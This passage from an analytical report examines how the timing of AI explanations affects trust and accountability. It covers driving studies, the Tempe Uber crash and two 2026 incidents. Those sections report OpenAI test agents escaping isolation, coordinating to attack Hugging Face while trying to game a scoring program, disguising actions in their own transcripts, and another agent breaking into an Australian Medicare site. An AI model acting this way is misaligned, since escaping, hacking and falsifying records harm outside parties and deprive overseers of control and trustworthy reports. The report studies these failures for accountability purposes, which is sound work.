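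On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a recorded voice explained each manoeuvre seven seconds in advance, for example with "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the manoeuvre. On the fourth, the car explained the manoeuvre in advance and asked the driver to approve it seven seconds later. The order of the drives varied between participants so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one drive.

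After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car, how much they liked it, their anxiety and their mental workload. The following table compares the ratings across the four drives. F is larger when the ratings differ more between drives, relative to their random variation, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if the type of drive had no effect. The last column, calculated from the published F values as 3F/(3F + 93), gives the share of the variation associated with the type of drive, after removing consistent differences between people.

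| Rating | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.81 | 0.008 | 13% |
| Preference | 3.66 | 0.027 | 11% |
| Workload | 2.23 | 0.09 | 7% |
| Anxiety | 0.53 | 0.67 | 2% |

Trust was highest when the explanation came before the action. It was significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for approval (p = 0.04). But when Du and colleagues averaged trust across the early and late explanations, it did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation (p = 0.48). They concluded that an explanation has to come before the action to increase trust.

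They also concluded that people preferred early explanations to late ones, but the only significant comparisons they report for preference are with the silent car and the car that asked for approval.

The effect of timing is hard to isolate in this experiment because the two drives had different events. The car that explained itself early met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. The car that explained itself late met a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to the events, such as the truck's abrupt stop, rather than the timing. The researchers also tested only one early time, seven seconds, so people may need less time than that or benefit from more.

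Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, had already reported results from eight people, apparently at an early stage of the same experiment. Average trust was 5.9 out of 7 with early explanations and 5.6 on each of the other three drives. None of the differences was significant and the researchers drew no conclusions from them, so the evidence from Michigan comes from the 32 people in the later paper.

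The drive on which the car asked for approval is the most relevant to accountability. People ranked it about as high for trust as the drive with early explanations, but they rated the car as less intelligent for asking (p = 0.041). The main reason to require a driver's approval is to let her stop a dangerous manoeuvre. Every manoeuvre in the experiment was reasonable, so it cannot show whether an explanation helps her do that.

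To explain an action in advance, the car must also know in advance what it will do. At 25 metres a second, a car giving seven seconds' notice has to recognise the problem 175 metres ahead. Thomas, writing for the university, reports that Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said advance explanations would depend on better information about roads and traffic.

### Risky moments and biased systems

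In *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), passengers rode in vehicles on real roads and saw explanations on a mixed-reality display, which adds computer graphics to the view of the surroundings. The explanations showed what the car had detected, what it was attending to, or both. They appeared either all the time or only in risky situations.

Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden. Ratings improved even when the display gave no reasons for the car's behaviour. In the terms used here, the passengers benefited from transparency and did not need an explanation. If a passenger can see that the car has detected the deer, she can probably work out why it brakes.

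Kim and colleagues also found that a calculated traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers had too much information. This rule is sensible for passengers, who need not act, but less useful for a driver who must approve a manoeuvre, because the risk may rise only when it is too late to ask her, as in the deer example.

The best time may also depend on how good the system is. *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) reports an experiment in which 303 people used either a biased or an unbiased AI system and received explanations before its output, after it, at both times or not at all. Early explanations seemed most valuable with the biased system, while late ones did better with the unbiased system. Designers can't easily apply this result, because they may not know that their system is biased, and if they do know, they should correct it.

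Giving participants both explanations tended to improve what Chen and colleagues call perceived trust calibration, whether or not bias was present. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system as much as it deserves. But participants can feel that their trust is well judged when it isn't, so this result is weaker than a finding that they caught more of the system's mistakes.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports an experiment that did measure performance. Participants had to detect deepfakes (images or recordings faked with AI) and received an AI's advice either while they were deciding or after they had made a first judgement. The advice helped them, but its timing made no difference to their performance. The experiment tested advice rather than explanations, so it does not contradict the Michigan result. It is still a reason to be cautious about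 assuming that timing which increases trust also improves decisions.

### A model of attention

"Before" covers anything from a second to an hour. Bairy and Fränzle, in *Efficiently Explained*, try to calculate a more precise time with the *SEEV model*, which Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2001. It predicts where people direct their attention from four factors:

- salience, or how much something stands out;
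- effort, or how hard it is to look there;
- expectancy, or how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear there;
- value, or how much that information matters to her.

In a simple version of the model, the score for each thing a driver could attend to is its salience plus expectancy plus value, minus effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road ahead scores 2 + 4 + 5 − 0 = 11 and a message on the dashboard scores 3 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 4. If she divides her attention in proportion to the scores, the message gets 4/15, or 27 per cent. A chime that raised the message's salience from 3 to 6 would increase its share to 7/18, or 39 per cent, and reduce the road's from 73 to 61 per cent.

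Bairy and Fränzle use the model to estimate workload. An explanation takes mental effort to process even if the passenger already knows its content. Silence can also lead to effort, because a passenger who does not understand a manoeuvre may look around for the cause. If the explanation comes too early, other events may push it out of her memory before she needs it.

The model is a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of repeated choices with uncertain results. At each moment the car can explain or wait, and the model gives probabilities for how the passenger will react. Software then finds the strategy with the lowest expected workload.

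In a simplified example with invented numbers, understanding an explanation takes a passenger 2 units of effort, and searching the road for a cause takes 5. Without an explanation, she searches with a probability of 0.8, so she spends 4 units on average. If an explanation doesn't help, she spends 2 units understanding it and may still search the road.

| Time of explanation | Chance that it fails | Expected effort |
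|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | 50% (she has forgotten it) | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.0 |
| 3 seconds before | 10% | 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 |
| 1 second before | 70% (she has not yet understood it) | 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8 |
| None | – | 4.0 |

The car should explain three seconds before the manoeuvre, but silence is better than an explanation one second before. After a month of similar trips, the probability that the passenger searches may be only 0.1. The penalty for silence is then 0.5 units, so the car should stop explaining this manoeuvre.

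That strategy makes sense for reducing effort, but accountability can require a different one. An experienced driver who approves a lane change still needs the reason for that lane change, even if the previous fifty had the same reason. A designer would have to add that requirement separately, because minimising workload does not imply it. Bairy (2025), in *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles*, also considers explanations for several people at once, who may well need them at different times.

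### Reacting to one word

The original model predicted a best window of about three seconds. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with 17 people in a university shop in a city centre, where noise and passers-by provided realistic distractions. The participants' average age was 44.7, and ten were women.

In the first part, participants saw the name of a colour and had to press the matching arrow key, while a shaking arrow pointed in another direction to distract them. Average reaction times ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up key to 3.16 seconds for the down key. In the second part, participants moved a figure between three lanes to collect coins of the colour named at the top of the screen. The name appeared for two seconds, followed by nine seconds of play. On average, participants took 2.58 seconds to act on the name.

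Bairy and colleagues consider this close to the predicted three seconds and conclude that people need at least three seconds to process a simple explanation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the average was below three seconds. The experiment also never varied how long before an event the word appeared, so it cannot show that three seconds is better than two or five.

The word was also an instruction rather than a reason. A player given the word "red" knows what to collect and doesn't have to judge whether red is a good choice. A driver who reads "Deer ahead, no safe shoulder" has to imagine the situation and compare the options. This probably takes longer, although an experienced driver might react faster to a deer than a player does to an arbitrary colour. Some of the 2.58 seconds may also have been spent waiting, if no coin of the right colour was within reach.

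An average is a poor basis for a deadline. If fourteen people took 2.2 seconds and three took 4.35, the average would also be 2.58 seconds, but a three-second deadline would be too short for those three. A designer would need to know how many participants took longer than three seconds, which Bairy and colleagues do not report.

The workload figures are harder to accept. Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The paper reports a correlation of 0.47 between effort and frustration with p = 0.09, but a weaker correlation of 0.39 between mental demand and performance with p = 0.017. With the same number of people, a stronger correlation always has a smaller p-value under the usual test. For 17 people, the p-values should be about 0.06 and 0.12, so neither result is significant at the conventional 0.05 level. A correlation of 0.39 would need about 37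 people to reach p = 0.017. This discrepancy undermines the claims about which kinds of workload are correlated, but does not affect the reaction times.

Bairy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that a game lacks the complexity and stakes of driving. They present the one-word task as a baseline for studying richer explanations. The 2.58-second figure is still useful as a rough estimate of how quickly ordinary people respond to the simplest possible message.

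### Taking back control

A driver who suddenly has to take over from the car has more to do than someone collecting coins. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) divides a takeover into two steps. In the first, the car asks the driver to take over and she takes hold of the steering wheel and pedals. In the second, she carries out whatever manoeuvre the traffic requires. The whole takeover usually lasts a few seconds, so even a short explanation at the start could use up much of the available time.

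One solution is to give the instruction first and the reason later. In *Why do I have to drive now?*, Körber and colleagues (2018) tested explanations of this kind with 40 people in a simulator. Everyone went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others, but only half received an explanation for each takeover request. According to Du and colleagues, the explanations did not significantly increase trust, but participants felt that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better.

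Bairy and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that delaying an explanation, for instance until 14 seconds after the request, can improve a driver's awareness of the situation. But the comparison group received no explanation. To show that the delay itself helped, the experiment would have needed a group that received the same explanation earlier.

Trust also changes during a drive. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured it repeatedly in two simulator experiments. Trust dropped after takeovers and malfunctions but recovered as the drive continued. In the second experiment, people with a more transparent system showed no such drop after a malfunction.

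Whether this is a success depends on what the driver knew. If she already understood the system's limits, the malfunction gave her no reason to trust it less. If the information merely reassured her, she may have trusted the car too much after it failed. Both cases can produce the same trust rating, so researchers would also have to check whether she intervened when she should have.

### What to leave out

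When time is short, an explanation has to be short too, and a designer must decide what to omit. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a formula from information theory to make this choice. Let X be the detailed facts, Z the simplified explanation and Y what the person needs to predict. The aim is to maximise

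I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

The first term measures how much the explanation reveals about what she needs to predict, and the second measures how much detail it contains. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the explanation simple.

Suppose the car's camera has seen one of eight equally likely things. A deer, a cow, a pedestrian and a fallen tree require braking, while a shadow, a puddle, a leaf and a plastic bag do not. Naming the object takes 3 bits of detail, since 2³ is 8. Stating only whether something solid is in the way takes 1 bit. Both messages give the driver the 1 bit she needs to predict whether the car will brake. If β = 0.2 is deducted for each bit of detail, the object's name scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the simpler message scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is better for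 her. An investigator who wants to know whether the car mistook a shadow for a deer needs all 3 bits.

Sanneman and colleagues explained to people what an agent was trying to achieve, varying the amount of detail, in a grid navigation task and a task in which the agent collected coloured samples. More complex explanations were associated with a higher workload in both tasks. Explanations that lost more of the relevant information were associated with poorer understanding on one test in both tasks, but on a second test only in the navigation task. These correlations favour short explanations but do not establish how much a person can take in before a deadline.

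Leaving out the reason can also be dangerous. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car told people, before it acted, what it would do, why, or both. People who received only the "what" drove least safely, and people who received both drove most safely. Those who received only the "why" felt most positive about the car, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would not have chosen the safest explanation.

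### Which actions people want explained

A robot that explained everything would quickly become annoying. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people from several academic institutions about a kitchen robot to find out which actions people want explained. In one scenario, the robot's owner asks it to put the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups from the table, because it cannot open the door with its hands full.

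Participants read at least three of six such scenarios. For each, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation (odds of 1), 77 per cent would want one at the next level (odds of 3.3). The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the analysis seems to treat them as independent.

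Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. A statement of the relevant circumstances, such as the robot's full hands, scored 4.4. Adding an unnecessary action reduced the score to 4.1. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9 and a list of its intentions 3.3, while the action alone scored only 1.5 and the overall goal alone 1.6. These ratings support the case for BDI agents, but they also show that listing all their stored beliefs and intentions is not the best way to explain a decision.

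Wang and colleagues turned these results into a program for BDI robots. The program keeps a list of the actions that a user expects to follow each action. If the robot is about to take an action that is not on the list, it explains itself and then adds the new pair of actions, so it explains each unusual sequence only once. If the user was out of the room for that explanation, the list will not match what she expects.

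The survey participants had no robot in front of them and no deadline. In a car, surprising actions often leave the least time for an explanation. Bairy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people mainly wanted explanations at critical moments, such as near-collisions. *Explainability in Automated Driving* distinguishes surprise at how the car behaves from surprise at something in the driving scene. If the car brakes for a deer, a passenger who was looking at her phone needs to learn why, while one who saw the deer may be frightened but doesn't need the explanation.

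A more specific question can also lead to a shorter explanation. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, developed a method for answering questions such as "why did you do X instead of F?" The program represents the agent's goals and plans as a tree. It finds the point where the paths to X and F separate, and leaves out of the explanation the goals and conditions they share above that point.

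In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the coffee shop. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. If someone asked why the car braked instead of swerving, the answer would leave out the deer, which is a reason to do either, and keep the steep drop beside the road.

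Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these answers and that the answers led to higher trust, a stronger feeling of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. But explaining had no clear benefit over not explaining, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, so a designer cannot assume that a timely explanation will help.

The method also works best when somebody asks a question. A driver with 0.21 seconds left can't ask one, so the car would have to guess which alternative she has in mind. If no alternative is named, Winikoff's program includes every reason that matters for any possible alternative, which makes the answer longer again.

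### Adding up the times

None of these experiments measures the whole process from the start of a computation to a driver's response. The following calculation is therefore a new estimate that combines figures from different sources. An explanation can influence an action only if

production + delivery + understanding + response ≤ time left,

where the time left ends when the action becomes irreversible.

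Suppose the software takes 0.2 seconds to produce a short explanation, as in the earlier scheduling example. If it shows one word on a screen, people take another 2.58 seconds to notice, understand and respond, using Bairy and colleagues' average, for a total of about 2.8 seconds. If a voice speaks six words, as in some of the Michigan explanations, the speech adds 2.4 seconds at 2.5 words a second, bringing the total to about 5.2 seconds.

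| Action | Time left | One word on a screen (2.8 s) | Six spoken words (5.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a deer 50 metres ahead at 90 km/h | 0.21 s | Too late | Too late |
| Correcting an exercise that a patient repeats every 4 seconds | 4 s | In time | Too late |
| A manoeuvre announced 7 seconds ahead, as in Michigan | 7 s | In time | In time |
| Taking a motorway exit 1 kilometre ahead at 90 km/h | 40 s | In time | In time |

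These totals are rough. Listeners may begin to understand a sentence before it ends, which would shorten the process. But a reason probably takes longer to consider than the name of a colour, and slower people need more than the average time, so a safe design should allow for more than 5.2 seconds. A different estimate could easily change whether there is enough time to use an explanation in the cases of the patient and the seven-second manoeuvre.

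In the deer case, a person would need about twelve times as long as the car has to respond to one word, even if the software took no time. With a stopping distance of 44.6 metres, the car would have to detect the deer 114 metres ahead to leave time for the one-word message, and 174 metres ahead for the spoken one. Better sensors might detect the deer that early on a straight road, but not when it jumps out from behind a tree.

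Faster software makes little difference once an explanation takes only a fraction of a second to compute. Cutting the computing time from 0.2 seconds to the 2.4 milliseconds that a trained explainer needs would shorten the spoken process by less than 4 per cent. Computing time matters much more for slow methods. An explanation that takes 27 seconds to compute would still be in time for the motorway exit, but not for any of the other actions in the table.

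The time left also depends on whether someone can undo the action. If the kitchen robot opens the dishwasher too early, its owner can tell it to close the door again, so she can still use an explanation that arrives afterwards. If the robot is about to throw away food that she wants to keep, the explanation has to reach her before the food is in the bin.

A driver has too little time to approve emergency braking, even if a law requires human oversight, but the designer can let her decide earlier. Before the journey, the car could explain why it will brake in its lane rather than leave the road to avoid an animal, and ask her to accept this rule. She could then take several minutes to consider the reasons and ask questions. Her approval would cover the rule but not the car's identification of an object ahead as a deer.

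## Incident investigations: finding who answers for a fast action

Investigators arrive after the action, so they depend on whatever the machine and the people around it recorded. Three cases show how much these records can vary. A test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona less than six seconds after detecting her. Software agents attacked an AI company over three days. Another agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks. The same questions apply to each case: what the records contained, how precise their times were, how long it took to learn which system had acted, who gave an account to whom, and what followed.

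### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

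Investigators built a timeline from the car's records of what its sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the software did next. Apart from the first radar detection, the classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's way |
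| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

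The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software first alerted the operator and planned a gradual slowdown. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

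The timeline also shows why the software recognised the danger so late. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

By a rough calculation, the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop the car within its own limits. At that point, it still predicted that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. The car was doing 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres a second. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, the figure used in the deer example, and had to take 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. The car would travel 25.6 metres during the build-up and slow to 15 metres a second, then need another 15²/14, or 16.1 metres, to stop.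 At its original speed, it covered those 41.7 metres in 2.1 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The forward-facing video alone would have suggested otherwise, because the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. But when police drove the same car along the road four days later under the same lighting, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

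Other records contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. A camera inside the car filmed her looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

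Uber supplied most of the data and had an interest in the result. Investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's built-in recorders, and the two sources agreed. Investigators had no independent source for the classifications. A communication delay also left them unable to tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. The order made no difference to the cause of the crash, but a court might need to know it in a dispute about who was in control at the moment of impact.

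Nobody received a usable explanation before the crash, because the operator's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and people in the colour game needed 2.58 seconds to respond to a single word. Uber still explained to investigators in detail what its software had done and why its engineers had designed it that way. The case therefore counts against the strong reading of the claim about timing, that accountability always requires an in-time explanation. It supports the weak reading, that accountability requires only timely records and a timely answer. Without the timed data, investigators would have had plenty of evidence against the distracted operator but little about the software's failure to keep track of the woman.

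The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. It also listed the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had no formal safety plan, had removed the second person from its test cars a few months earlier, and rarely checked the videos that could have revealed phone use.

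Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with a second person back in the car and a speed limit of 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and no longer delayed emergency braking. In a simulation of the crash, Uber found that a version from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

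An NTSB investigation does not assign legal fault, and US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That left others to hold people to account. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within weeks. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

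Lima and colleagues warned that responsibility may shift from a system's designers to the people closest to the harm, and the criminal outcome fits that pattern. But they argued that explanations cause this shift, whereas here the investigation drew attention to the company's failures. The prosecutor also cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture. An earlier report might have made no difference, because criminal liability requires more than poor safety management.

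### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the test agents isolated, but some reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI dates the key events to the minute.

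Precise times did not lead to quick attribution. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity that at first seemed unrelated, in its own research systems. On 20 July, staff investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them.

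Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account where the agents had stored their files. Each company had part of the evidence, and they learned that they were investigating the same incident only through the comparison. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

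Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that someone or something had taken over a shared software store. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

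Faster explanations would not have solved this problem, because the company had the information in time to act. The first of those two alerts came two weeks before the attack, and staff had correctly identified the test responsible. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

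On 19 July, speed mattered more. The alert came at 12.03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained further control of OpenAI's own computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. An immediate automatic shutdown might have prevented this, even before anyone understood why the agents were doing it.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The main result, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day as OpenAI's report.

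These records show that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete because of errors in the test. They began looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work, and the attack grew out of that effort. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

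The written reasoning also provided evidence that system logs usually lack. It showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it went beyond their assigned tasks, and that they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. An investigator who had seen only the agents' actions might have struggled to explain why they continued after they had worked out how to produce the answers.

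Even with all this reasoning on record, accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and Hugging Face's report suggested the same, according to Fortune (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Both explanations involve cheating on the test, but they suggest different repairs. Protecting the answers better would address the first, while improving the scoring design and removing impossible tasks would address the second. Neither account is certain, because written reasoning may misrepresent what produced a decision.

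Some of the evidence was also unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had disguised some of their actions, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. METR found only small-scale alterations, but an investigator cannot fully trust a record that the agent under investigation can change, even if its time stamps are precise. Hugging Face's records were useful partly because they came from another organisation.

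Identifying individual agents was difficult too. The agents chose their own names, and the researchers at first took one name for a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it belonged to the main coordinating agent. They had to reconstruct the times of many messages, which may have introduced small errors. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not explain why so many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July.

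However, which of the 1,200 agents did what hardly matters for accountability in Bovens's sense, because OpenAI ran all of them and has to answer for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was the main driver of the attack. That finding helps engineers decide which model to withdraw, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. The finding would matter more to a court if two companies had supplied the models.

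METR and Redwood were also a limited forum. OpenAI set the period and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so it could not judge how the company had handled the earlier alerts. METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish to keep companies cooperative had influenced some of its wording.

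A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted AI companies to give outsiders the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. The comparison is fair on independence, because Congress gave the NTSB its mandate and Uber could not edit the findings, but the NTSB also relied on data that Uber supplied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

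### The Medicare portal

The third case began before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light afterwards. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages released in November 2026. The intrusion happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Published accounts use both dates, so a timeline has to specify its time zone.

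OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. It found the case during a review of past agent activity that it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, and it used a public address for security tips. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

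The stored records were detailed enough for OpenAI to say, almost three months later, that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Rather than rely on this assurance alone, the Australian government set up a task force and began a forensic investigation with the help of its signals intelligence agency, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

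The first public account was incomplete. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, his deputy said the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared to have been "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

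Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned it was better to warn people on the basis of partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This nearly met Bovens's full definition of an account, because a company representative answered questions from a forum that could pass judgement in public.

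The forum's power was less clear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A separate Senate inquiry had asked him and the head of Anthropic, a rival AI company, to attend its hearing, according to the Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). In October, the government was still examining whether the intrusion had broken Australian law and was considering a duty to report such incidents. The intrusion also gave the government another argument for the AI safety law it planned to introduce in 2027.

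The delay seems to have caused little direct harm, and ministers described the incident as minor. But Services Australia could not start checking the weakness in its website until September, and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. The delay also prevented officials from questioning OpenAI soon after the incident.

The case also shows how expensive it can be to find an incident in stored records. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Recording an agent's actions may be cheap, but the records are of little use to the people affected if nobody examines them. An alert when the agent got past the website's restrictions would probably have cost far less than searching months of logs afterwards.

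### How delay affected the accounts

The table compares how long it took the people involved to learn about each incident after it started. For Medicare, the first figure is an upper limit because OpenAI may have found the intrusion shortly before documenting it.

| | Tempe | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the main events | 5.6 seconds | About three days | About an hour |
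| Developer learns that its system was involved | Almost at once | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Affected party or authorities learn who was involved | Almost at once | 9 days | 84 days |
| Detailed findings or first questioning in public | 20 months | 46 days | 109 days |

The fastest action was the easiest to attribute, because the police in Tempe found a damaged car with Uber's operator in it. The agents on the internet left traces that people had to connect to the agents' owner. A system's speed may therefore be a smaller obstacle to accountability than its invisibility. The Medicare case is the clearest example, because the intrusion took about an hour and nobody might ever have answered for it if OpenAI had kept quiet.

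Early and late accounts also served different purposes. Hugging Face and Services Australia needed a quick warning, even an incomplete one, to protect their systems. The NTSB needed many months to examine Uber's training, supervision and management. If it had reported after one week, it would probably have blamed the operator and written little about the company. Requiring a full explanation before any warning delays the warning, as happened in Australia, and requiring that explanation immediately produces accounts that later turn out to be wrong.

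These cases show that late accounts are possible and that delay can be harmful, but not how often poor timing makes accountability fail. They became well known because they were serious and because somebody identified the system responsible. Incidents that nobody detected or traced are missing, and they are the ones most likely to support the claim that accountability fails without timely information. Two of the three also involve the same company, the same summer and agents under test. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. A study of all those cases, including the minor ones, would give a much better idea of how often the records were good enough.

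### Finding the fault in a log

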